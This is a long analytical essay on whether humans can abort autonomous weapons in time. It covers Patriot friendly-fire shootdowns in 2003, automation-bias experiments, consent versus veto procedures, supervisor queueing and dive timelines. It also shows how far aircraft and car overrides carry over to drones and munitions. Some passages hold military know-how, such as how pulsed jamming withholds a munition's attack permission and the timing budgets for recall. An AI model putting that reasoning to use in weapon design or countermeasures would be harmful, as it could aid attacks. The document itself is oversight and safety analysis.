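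Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its link, its satellite navigation and a clear view of the target, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the software tracks the target steadily for a few seconds. If one good reading is enough to restore permission, the munition may attack on evidence that is still poor, much as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX resumed after each override.

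When the camera on Scaleout's drone loses the target, the drone flies to the target's last known position and keeps searching. Once it finds the target again with enough confidence, it immediately resumes steering towards it. This makes it good at pursuing a vehicle that disappears behind trees, but if a similar vehicle has taken the first one's place, a single confident detection could direct the attack at the wrong vehicle.

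Oktenli's remedy is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Permission should end as soon as a required condition fails, and return only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, which keeps the boiler from switching constantly around 20.

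He leaves the exact conditions open, since a munition near civilians needs different ones from a system that defends a base against a mass attack. Instead, he sets out a process in four parts:

1. Designers define the evidence that each action requires. Navigating might need only a rough position, while attacking might need a confirmed target, healthy sensors and a recent message from the operator. Lawyers and commanders can review these conditions before anyone uses the weapon.
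2. Designers write separate rules for losing permission and for regaining it. One clean video frame should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones.
3. The software ties each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the operator approved an attack on one truck and the software has since begun to track another, the approval lapses. It also lapses if the navigation data or the software version changes.
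4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They jam the weapon in pulses, feed it decoys and record its permissions throughout, to see whether any return too early.

Much of this fits existing US policy, which already requires a weapon to end an engagement or seek further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within its limits. Oktenli mainly adds the rule for recovery and the requirement that testers measure permission over time.

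Suppose an enemy jams the link in pulses, three seconds on and one second off. If permission to attack returns with the first good reading, the munition is allowed to attack a quarter of the time, and the enemy partly controls when. If permission returns only after five straight seconds of good readings, it never returns while the pulses continue.

One objection is that if jamming reduces what a weapon is permitted to do, an enemy could protect an area by jamming it constantly. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming, and the weapon would attack on evidence that may be wrong. He proposes that designers decide in advance what a jammed weapon may still do, such as navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. The weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the missing evidence. It could still be allowed to attack some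 types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed on them.

His reply is convincing about the danger of acting on bad evidence, but it doesn't remove the military disadvantage. A munition that may watch a tank but not attack it leaves the tank safe for as long as the jamming lasts. Slow recovery also makes jamming easier. With the five-second rule, a half-second burst every five seconds would be enough to keep permission withheld, so the enemy would need to transmit only a tenth of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. Fresh operator input would help, because an authenticated message could get through in one of the 4.5-second gaps and restore permission at once.

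His exception for some types of target reduces the drawback further, but no operator can stop an attack made under it. An army could reasonably allow this for attacks on a warship far out at sea. Judging by the Ukrainian hit rates, armies would be tempted to allow it for ordinary vehicles too, and a pickup truck may belong to soldiers or farm workers.

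## What a human supervisor can do in the seconds available

Even when the radio link works, someone has to decide to send the abort command. Some of the best-documented failures to abort involve Patriot, a highly automated air-defence missile system that US Army crews have supervised since 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

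A crew can run the Patriot system in two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks the main fault of automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, the crew has few ways to influence what it does.

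### The Tornado: about one minute

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew below was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When no answer came, the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

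Accounts differ on how long the crew had. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 article from an American policy group, claims that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. The Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Board's figure is much better supported. It also makes the case weaker support for the five-second minimum the article proposes before lethal decisions, because the crew had about twelve times that long and still fired.

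To prevent the shootdown, the crew only had to withhold the launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode they had to halt it. In both modes, they needed a reason to doubt the symbol. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile but doesn't name the mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic".

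Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Board of Inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and saw less of the airspace than other units did. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The Tornado's reply in the other mode failed, most likely because of a power fault that its cockpit did not display.

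Patriot's computer classified tracks as hostile partly because they gave no IFF reply. The missing reply therefore helped produce the missile symbol, and then seemed to the crew to confirm it. The computer's other criteria were broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The RAF's Board of Inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes of the shootdown.

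### The F/A-18: an order with two effects

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a radar to falsely detect a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the launchers prepared to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor's seeker switched on, it locked onto a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run near Karbala.

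Before the standby rule, the weapon would fire unless someone vetoed it. Under the rule it needed someone's consent, but a routine order to get ready counted as that consent. The equivalent on a munition's control panel would be a single button that both armed the warhead and approved the attack.

After the launch, the crew could still have aborted the interceptor. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an F/A-18, since they thought they were shooting at a missile. U.S. Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board states how many seconds the crew had.

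The Defense Science Board found that Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, and that none of them caused damage or deaths. But those nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system had misidentified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then have been false, even though it would have identified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly. Two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were of friendly aircraft. A crew told only how accurate the system is will expect a much smaller share of its engagements to be mistakes.

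### Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado resembles a commission error, although the crew had little contrary evidence.

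*Automation*, a study of decision aids outside weapons, compared people facing the same tasks and events with and without an automated aid. It found that omission errors, in which people miss events the aid fails to announce, came from having the aid rather than from general carelessness. People with the aid did modestly better on the events where it made no error. In a 1999 experiment of this kind, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the critical events, compared with 59 percent for students whose aid failed to announce them. When the aid gave wrong advice that other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

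In an experiment published by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman in 2007, eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some versions of the computer aid recommended a match, while another only organised the information. The aid was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. People were faster with correct advice than without help. When the 80 percent aid was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a match than if it had only organised the information. At 60 percent, both kinds of aid did harm when they were wrong.

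Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the results are better evidence of how knowledge affects trust than of how often a trained crew would be wrong.

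Trust can also affect who feels responsible for an attack. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warns designers of military systems that an operator who approves a computer's choice with one click may feel that the computer made the decision.

### Consent and veto

Engineers distinguish management by consent, in which the machine waits for approval, from management by exception, in which it acts unless someone vetoes the action.

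Suppose a system recommends 100 attacks, of which 5 are on the wrong target. The operator has time to examine 80 of the 100 and recognises 70 percent of the wrong attacks among those 80. The table compares this with an operator who trusts the system too much and recognises only 20 percent. It assumes that neither operator rejects a valid target.

| Procedure | Share of examined mistakes recognised | Attacks on wrong targets | Valid attacks held back |
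|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 70% | 1.2 | 19 |
| Veto | 70% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Consent | 20% | 3.2 | 19 |
| Veto | 20% | 4.2 | 0 |

Consent prevents one extra mistake in each case, the one that the operator had no time to examine, but it also stops 19 valid attacks. An operator who trusts the system too much lets through two more mistakes under either procedure. If that operator hurries through all 100 to clear the backlog, and still recognises a fifth of the mistakes, four wrong attacks go ahead under consent, as many as under veto.

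In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared three ways of controlling drones in a simulated search for targets. Twelve people controlled one, two or four drones manually, by consent (the computer acted only if the person approved) or by exception (the computer acted unless the person vetoed it). For half of them the computer's advice was always right, and for the other half it was wrong 5 percent of the time. People performed clearly better with consent than with manual control or exception. The effect of consent on workload was less simple, because people's ratings also depended on the number of drones and how reliable the advice was.

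Another experiment gave a different result. One operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a limited time, and the experiment compared four levels of computer support. The veto procedure did best on several measures of performance but also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target, so an average score can favour a procedure that leads to the worst mistakes.

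Operators in that experiment performed worst with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. They tried to improve the schedule of all four drones at once and became overwhelmed.

Getting permission to fire may also take longer than the time available. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force took over all authority to fire Patriots, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission first, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. He thinks operators who insist on checking everything during a mass attack may let real missiles through.

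Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, ships' close-in guns that shoot at incoming threats as a last resort. Operators switch them on and set the limits for a target's speed and angle of approach. The guns also destroy friendly targets that fall within those limits. Operators can physically disable a gun that stops responding, but their most useful decisions come before the attack, when there is time to think about what else might fly past.

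### Redirecting Tomahawks

Controllers who redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight have far more time than a weapon's final dive allows, but one person may be responsible for many missiles. When a new target appears, the controller has to find a missile that has the right warhead and enough fuel to reach it in time, and decide whether that missile's original target can be left alone.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who became an engineer, studied this task with the systems engineer Stephanie Guerlain. They used a "decision ladder", a diagram that shows the steps between noticing something and acting on it, and what the person knows after each step. It helped them identify which steps a computer could take over in the Navy's new control system and, equally important to them, which it should not. For instance, a computer is well suited to calculating which missiles can reach a target,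 but deciding that the old target matters less depends on things that may not be in its data.

Cummings and Guerlain then tested how many missiles one person could manage. In an experiment published in 2007, 42 Navy personnel each monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had less situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic controllers, whose performance declines similarly when they go from 10 or 11 aircraft to 17. Performance in the experiment also dropped once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

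In Cummings's simulations, some controllers concentrated on answering chat messages while missiles needed redirecting, even though she had told them to put the missiles first.

This does not show that one person can safely supervise 12 diving munitions. The missiles flew themselves for long periods, and the controllers were choosing new targets rather than checking video for civilians.

### How waiting time grows

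A supervisor with several drones may be looking at the wrong one when trouble starts. Suppose each drone finds something that needs checking once a minute on average, at random moments, and each check takes the supervisor five seconds on average. With N drones, the supervisor is busy for a share of the time

ρ = N × 5 / 60

and a new request waits on average

waiting time = 5 × ρ / (1 − ρ) seconds

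before the supervisor even looks at it. (This is the standard formula for a single queue in which both the gaps between requests and the lengths of the checks vary at random.) The last column of the table gives the share of requests that wait longer than the 4.44 seconds available in the Switchblade's 45-degree dive.

| Drones | Share of time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 4.44 s |
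|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.5 s | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 s | 13% |
| 6 | 50% | 5 s | 32% |
| 8 | 67% | 10 s | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 s | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 s | 85% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all |

Going from three drones to six triples the average wait, and adding two more doubles it. In this example, the 70 percent limit that Cummings and Guerlain found falls between eight and nine drones. With six drones, the supervisor is idle half the time and may feel comfortable, but almost a third of requests wait longer than an entire dive allows.

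The assumed five seconds per check is also optimistic. Drivers in experiments needed longer than that to understand a traffic scene, and a supervisor who switches between drones has to understand a new scene each time. If a check took ten seconds, six drones would fully occupy the supervisor.

Requests may also arrive together. If ten munitions dived at once, the supervisor would take about 45 seconds to get to the last one. An army can avoid this delay by letting only one or two attack at a time, but it then loses much of the advantage of having ten.

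### Ukraine: a review that may exist only in name

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, argues that armies can end up with human approval in name only when there are more targets than people can review or attacks move faster than people can react. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and allocate the weapons, and Ukrainian officials insist that the system only filters information. The article asks when this validation becomes a fiction because exhausted analysts "rubber-stamp" what they cannot properly re-evaluate.

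At its peak, the system would produce one identification every 50 seconds, day and night. One analyst could not keep up, but if each check took five minutes, the work would take about 1,000 hours a week, which 25 people could do working 40 hours each. Many of the identified assets probably never become targets. Whether the review is a formality depends on how many people do it and how many recommendations they reject. The article gives neither figure, so its examples justify concern but don't settle the question.

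According to the article, rubber-stamping has already occurred elsewhere, including in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently.

Ukraine has also given up human approval of each strike by its Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy Russian drones in the air. The article defends this because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The argument is strong when everything in that part of the sky is an uncrewed enemy drone, but Patriot crews also believed their targets were uncrewed when they fired on crewed aircraft.

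### Stops that worked, and what helps

People have caught false alarms from automated systems. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) relays a reporter's account in which false missile tracks appeared on a Patriot crew's screens and a technician ran in shouting, "Don't shoot!" In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

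Both stops depended on knowledge from outside the system. Petrov had an idea of what a nuclear attack would look like, and several minutes to think. The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado had trained mainly on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. Successful stops are hard to count, because an attack that never happened seldom leads to an inquiry.

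After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to query it about a track. Trainees now practise incidents like the two shootdowns. Hawley welcomes the changes but thinks they fall well short. Training is not much longer than before, and soldiers still move to other jobs before they become proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes still occur, especially when events don't follow the script. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

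Even a good crew will struggle to stay alert. Hawley quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Practice doesn't make that easy, so designers have to help. Rovira's results suggest that displays should show the evidence along with the recommendation, or even in place of it. In the Tornado case, a display could have shown the Patriot crew that the missing IFF reply was already part of the classification. In the truck case, it could highlight the object that the software classifies as a launcher, so that the operator can compare it with the spades.

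Skilled users need clear displays too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots, and recommends standards for what users must understand about a system. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes* disaster to earlier flaws in how the military bought and developed the software. It also quotes a US Navy review that found designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on trained operators.

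Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air-defence systems and found that automation had moved their operators from active control to passive supervision. They think operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choices. Operators also need an abort button. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fell short on the first three requirements, even with a minute to decide. Bode and Watts warn that training is necessary but cannot fix everything, because some tasks give operators too little to base a decision on.

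### People choose wrong targets too

On 23 March 2003, the day after the Tornado was hit, an American A-10 aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes the attack to poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting. Investigators concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. Eighteen Marines died in the battle, and the investigators could not establish whether friendly or enemy fire killed ten of them. Also in that war, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

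Such mistakes kill civilians too. U.S. Central Command found that a coalition airstrike on an Islamic State checkpoint in Iraq in March 2015 had probably killed four non-combatants, possibly including a child.

More time and several sources of information do not always help. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fighting, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to shoot, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

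Ramos still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat, where he thinks judging people's intentions matters too much. But he believes that software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. A weapon with such software could require approval from both the human and the software before an attack starts, and let either one stop it. If the human misses 30 percent of wrong targets and the software misses 40 percent, together they would miss only 12 percent, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. In the truck case, the mistakes might well be related, because the operator and the software would be looking at the same video.

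## Whether aircraft and car designs can support recall in combat

Pilots and drivers get tired, distracted and confused much as weapon operators do, yet their overrides usually work. Six features help: a person is present and roughly informed, no enemy can cut the controls, a warning can come early, the vehicle has a safe state to go to, the override works independently of the automation, and the override stays in force. At least one of these was missing in most of the crashes described earlier. An armed drone can have some of them, and how much the missing ones matter depends on how much time the drone has left.

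### Six features of a civilian override

A drone operator has only a delayed camera picture and may have several other drones to watch. Campaigners for human control of autonomous weapons want operators to have much more than this. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller quotes the conditions that most proposals follow: the human should be fully aware of the target area, be able to react to unexpected changes, have enough time to deliberate about the target, and have a quick way to abort the attack.

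Heller, a law professor, doubts that anyone can meet these conditions in combat. He thinks people trust automation too much or, after a warning about its errors, too little, and that they make mistakes when they have to switch suddenly from an easy task to a demanding one. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether too much or too little trust was to blame. Heller cites the *Vincennes* as a case of too little trust in the ship's combat system, while Puscas blames too much. But an operator who approved the target seconds ago knows something about it, so the condition that the human be informed is partly met.

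A pilot's disconnect button is wired to the autopilot, but a drone or munition without a cable can be controlled only through a link, such as radio, that the enemy can disrupt. Some small drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, but the fibre can snag or break and it limits the drone's range.

Cars with conditional automation can give ten seconds' warning because the end of the motorway is known in advance. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a similar rule for robots: time a warning of failure according to how long the user will need to adjust. A munition can follow this rule for its own actions, such as by announcing a dive ten seconds beforehand. It can't warn the operator that people are about to step out of a truck, so early warning also only partly applies to munitions.

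In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) count a state as safe only if the vehicle can still perform some manoeuvre that keeps it out of danger indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is unsafe even though it has not hit anything, because it cannot brake in time. It became unsafe when its stopping distance exceeded its distance to the wall. A car or a hovering drone can complete its escape by stopping, but a fixed-wing munition can only pull up and circle until its battery runs out, so its safe state is temporary.

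The aircraft and car practice of keeping an override independent of the automation can be applied fully to weapons. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common design in which a separate monitor watches the main controller, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so it can supervise a pilot or a neural network. A weapon could have a separate receiver with its own connection to the flight control and the fuze, as missiles on test ranges do. The receiver would add weight and cost, which matter more on a cheap drone.

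An override that stays in force also transfers fully from aircraft and cars to weapons, because combat does not prevent a designer from building an abort that way. Engineers call an override "latched" if it holds until a separate release condition is met, and "unlatched" if the automatic system regains control as soon as the trigger disappears. Pilots' trim inputs on the 737 MAX were in effect unlatched, because the automatic trim could start again five seconds after the inputs stopped.

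| Feature | In aircraft and cars | In an armed drone | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and informed human | Someone on board who can see or feel the trouble | A delayed picture, and possibly other drones to watch | In part |
| Control path no enemy can cut | A few metres of wire | A radio link that jamming or terrain can cut | No, except on drones with a cable |
| Enough warning | Several seconds for limits the system can foresee | Several seconds before a dive, but none for people who appear during it | In part |
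| Safe state | Standing still, or steady flight until landing | Circling for a limited time, if the munition can still pull up | In part |
| Independent override | Separate switches and backup controls | A separate receiver and path to the flight control or fuze | Yes |
| Override that stays in force | Automation that stays off until someone restores it | An abort that holds until the operator approves a new attack | Yes |

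Whether a recall succeeds despite the gaps depends on the time budget. No published source gives all the values for a real attack, so the timelines below rest mostly on assumptions.

### A small drone without a link

Suppose a small attack drone locks onto a vehicle from 400 metres away and then loses its link. That is the shorter of the distances reported for the Ukrainian TFL-1 module.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
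|---|---|---|
| Distance at lock-on | 400 m | Reported for the TFL-1 |
| Speed | 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) | Assumption |
| Time to impact | 14.4 s | Calculated |
| Time to turn away | 1 s | Assumption |
| Operator notices, judges and presses the button | 5 s | Assumption |
| Delay on a working link | 0.2 s | Assumption |

With a working link, the operator would have

14.4 − 1 − 5 − 0.2 = 8.2 seconds

to spare. Without one, the command never arrives.

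If the link fails partway through the approach, the operator must recall the drone before that point. If the drone loses contact 200 metres from the target, 7.2 seconds have passed since it locked on. The operator and the link take 5.2 seconds, so the margin shrinks from 8.2 seconds to 2. If contact ends more than about 255 metres from the target, there is no margin.

### A loitering munition in a ten-second dive

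The munition diving on the pickup truck has a working link in this example. Assume that it starts its dive 600 metres from the truck, measured along its path, and flies at a constant 60 metres per second. It will hit after 10 seconds. Assume also that it needs 2 seconds to pull out, about what the formula for the F-16's pull-up gives for a 75-degree dive at 3 g. The operator takes 5 seconds and the link 1 second in total, for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back. These are assumptions too. The margin is

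10 − 2 − 5 − 1 = 2 seconds.

The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Time available before the pull-out | Operator, link and any wait | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| The spades become visible 1 s into the dive | 7 s | 6 s | 1 s |
| The spades become visible 2 s into the dive | 6 s | 6 s | 0 s |
| The spades become visible 5 s into the dive | 3 s | 6 s | −3 s |
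| The link takes 2 s | 8 s | 7 s | 1 s |
| The link takes 3 s | 8 s | 8 s | 0 s |
| The operator takes 7 s | 8 s | 8 s | 0 s |
| The operator watches four drones | 8 s | 8.5 s on average | −0.5 s on average |

The row for four drones uses the earlier queue formula and its assumptions. Requests wait 2.5 seconds on average, but waits vary so much that only about a quarter are longer than the two-second margin. If all four drones dived together, the operator would not look at the last one until 15 seconds after the dives began, five seconds after it had hit its target.

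The most common problem is probably that the operator sees a reason to recall the munition too late, because the picture gets sharper as the munition approaches. Suppose the camera is 640 pixels wide and has a 20-degree field of view. A metre-long spade seen side-on covers about three pixels at 600 metres and six at 300. If the operator needs six pixels to distinguish a spade from a rifle, they can do so only halfway through the dive, three seconds too late to recall the munition. A camera that can zoom would help more than a faster link.

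### An uncrewed fighter before and after it fires

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes a possible successor to the uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed ones. A commander would authorise it to attack enemy bombers in a war zone, and it would launch missiles when it identified them. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023.

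In a hypothetical case, an aircraft reports a target 30 seconds before it launches a missile. A distant supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge the target, the satellite link takes 1.5 seconds and the aircraft takes 0.5 seconds to cancel the launch, which leaves 18 seconds to spare. If the aircraft fires within 12 seconds of reporting the target, no time is left to spare. Before the launch, recall can work much as it does for a crewed aircraft, since the aircraft can turn away and land with its missiles unused.

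Recalling the aircraft after launch doesn't recall the missile. A missile that flies 40 km at an average of 1,000 metres per second takes 40 seconds to reach its target. If the supervisor learns five seconds after launch that the supposed bomber is an airliner, 35 seconds remain before impact. But Horowitz also imagines a next-generation missile that nobody can overrule after launch. If the fighter carried that missile, the supervisor couldn't use the remaining time to stop it.

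If the missile had a receiver and could destroy itself within 1 second of a command (another assumption), the supervisor would have 22.5 seconds to spare. For a long-range shot, then, whether the missile has a receiver matters far more than how fast the supervisor reacts. The Patriot system gives its operators a way to abort a missile in flight.

### Designs that do carry over

Clear displays are easy to adapt from aircraft and cars to weapons. The operator's screen can show the munition's permission state, whether the warhead is live and how many seconds remain to pull up. The F-16's ground-collision system already uses a similar quantity, called "time available", which is zero when a recovery would barely scrape the ground. With a countdown, the operator would also know when an abort can no longer turn the munition away and only disarming the warhead might help.

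Automation should never stop or hand over control without alerting the operator. The F-16 system tells the pilot when an automatic recovery begins and ends. Hobbs and colleagues mention "heartbeat" signals, regular messages whose absence reveals a failure. A munition with no link can't report anything, but the operator's station can detect the missing heartbeat and sound an alarm to warn the operator that an abort may no longer get through.

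Designers disagree about automatic resumption. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes a button that interrupts an automatic system for a set time, after which the system announces that it is restarting. It argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting can be slow and costly. Operators might well hesitate to abort, too, if it meant losing an expensive munition. But a munition that resumed its attack after ten seconds would repeat a dangerous feature of the 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down again after pilots had corrected it. A safer way to avoid losing the munition is to have it return to circling after an abort and attack again only with fresh approval.

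Weapons can also use a default action for when no human answers, with some adapting. If a car's driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car stops. A munition that asks for permission to attack and gets no answer should likewise not attack. Once the munition has begun its dive, silence is ambiguous because an operator who sees nothing wrong has no reason to send a command. Train builders solved a similar problem with the dead man's handle, which stops the train when the driver lets go. A munition could require the operator to hold down a switch throughout the dive, and abort the attack if the operator released it or the link was lost. The military objection is the same as for any permission that expires.

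The escape must also be safe. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* calls for an override or shutdown to avoid causing accidental harm. For a munition, this means choosing an escape path that does not hit the houses behind the truck.

### Letting the munition abort by itself

In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft went into a dive. It fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times with increasing urgency, but the student could not respond. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

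Software on a munition could likewise break off an attack when no human command can arrive in time. In the ten-second dive, the spades became recognisable 300 metres from the truck, and the munition had to pull out by 120 metres. It covers those 180 metres in three seconds, which is too little time for the operator, but software as fast as Scaleout's could examine about 100 camera frames. Such software would also work on the small drone that had lost its link.

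The main difficulty is false alarms. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that unneeded recoveries, or "nuisances", disrupt pilots and undermine their trust. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

Engineers therefore measured how late the automatic recovery system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds, and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers used the pilots' ratings to settle on 1.5 seconds of time available. If an automatic recovery begins with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which causes fewer nuisance activations but gives less protection.

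After a false abort, a munition may only have to circle and dive again, though even that delay can be dangerous for soldiers under fire. A commander who thinks the software aborts too often will want to turn it off, as the F-16 pilots would have.

The F-16's Auto GCAS leaves the pilot flying if a system it relies on has failed, because a recovery based on bad data might fly the aircraft into the ground. A weapon would need the opposite rule. A munition without a link has no pilot to fall back on, so a failed camera or detector should end the attack, provided that the munition can still pull up safely.

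### What the software would have to recognise

Auto GCAS can rely on a stored map because hills don't move, and it can treat every hill as the same danger. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes systems that detect aircraft on a collision course and either recommend a manoeuvre to the pilot or fly it automatically. These systems still don't need information about who is on board the other aircraft or what they intend to do.

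To abort an attack for the right reasons, a munition's software would have to detect some of the following:

- people near the target who were not there when the operator approved the attack
- a target that no longer matches the one the operator approved
- civilians, surrendering soldiers or wounded fighters
- a protected symbol or building, such as a red cross or a hospital
- a failure in its own sensors or navigation

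Checking a hospital's position against a stored map most resembles checking terrain. Recognising civilians resembles it least, because their status depends on what they are doing as well as what they look like. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the law protects soldiers who have surrendered but allows attacks on civilians who take part in the fighting. A man lifting a long object out of a truck could be protected or open to attack, and a sharper image may not show which.

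No sensor can detect a changed order, because the truck looks exactly as it did before.

Auto GCAS was also easier to approve. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. Engineers can test a simple, understandable monitor thoroughly even when the controller it supervises is too complex to verify. A monitor that had to recognise people in video would almost certainly use machine learning, so it could be as hard to verify as the targeting software. If both were trained on similar images, they might make the same mistakes.

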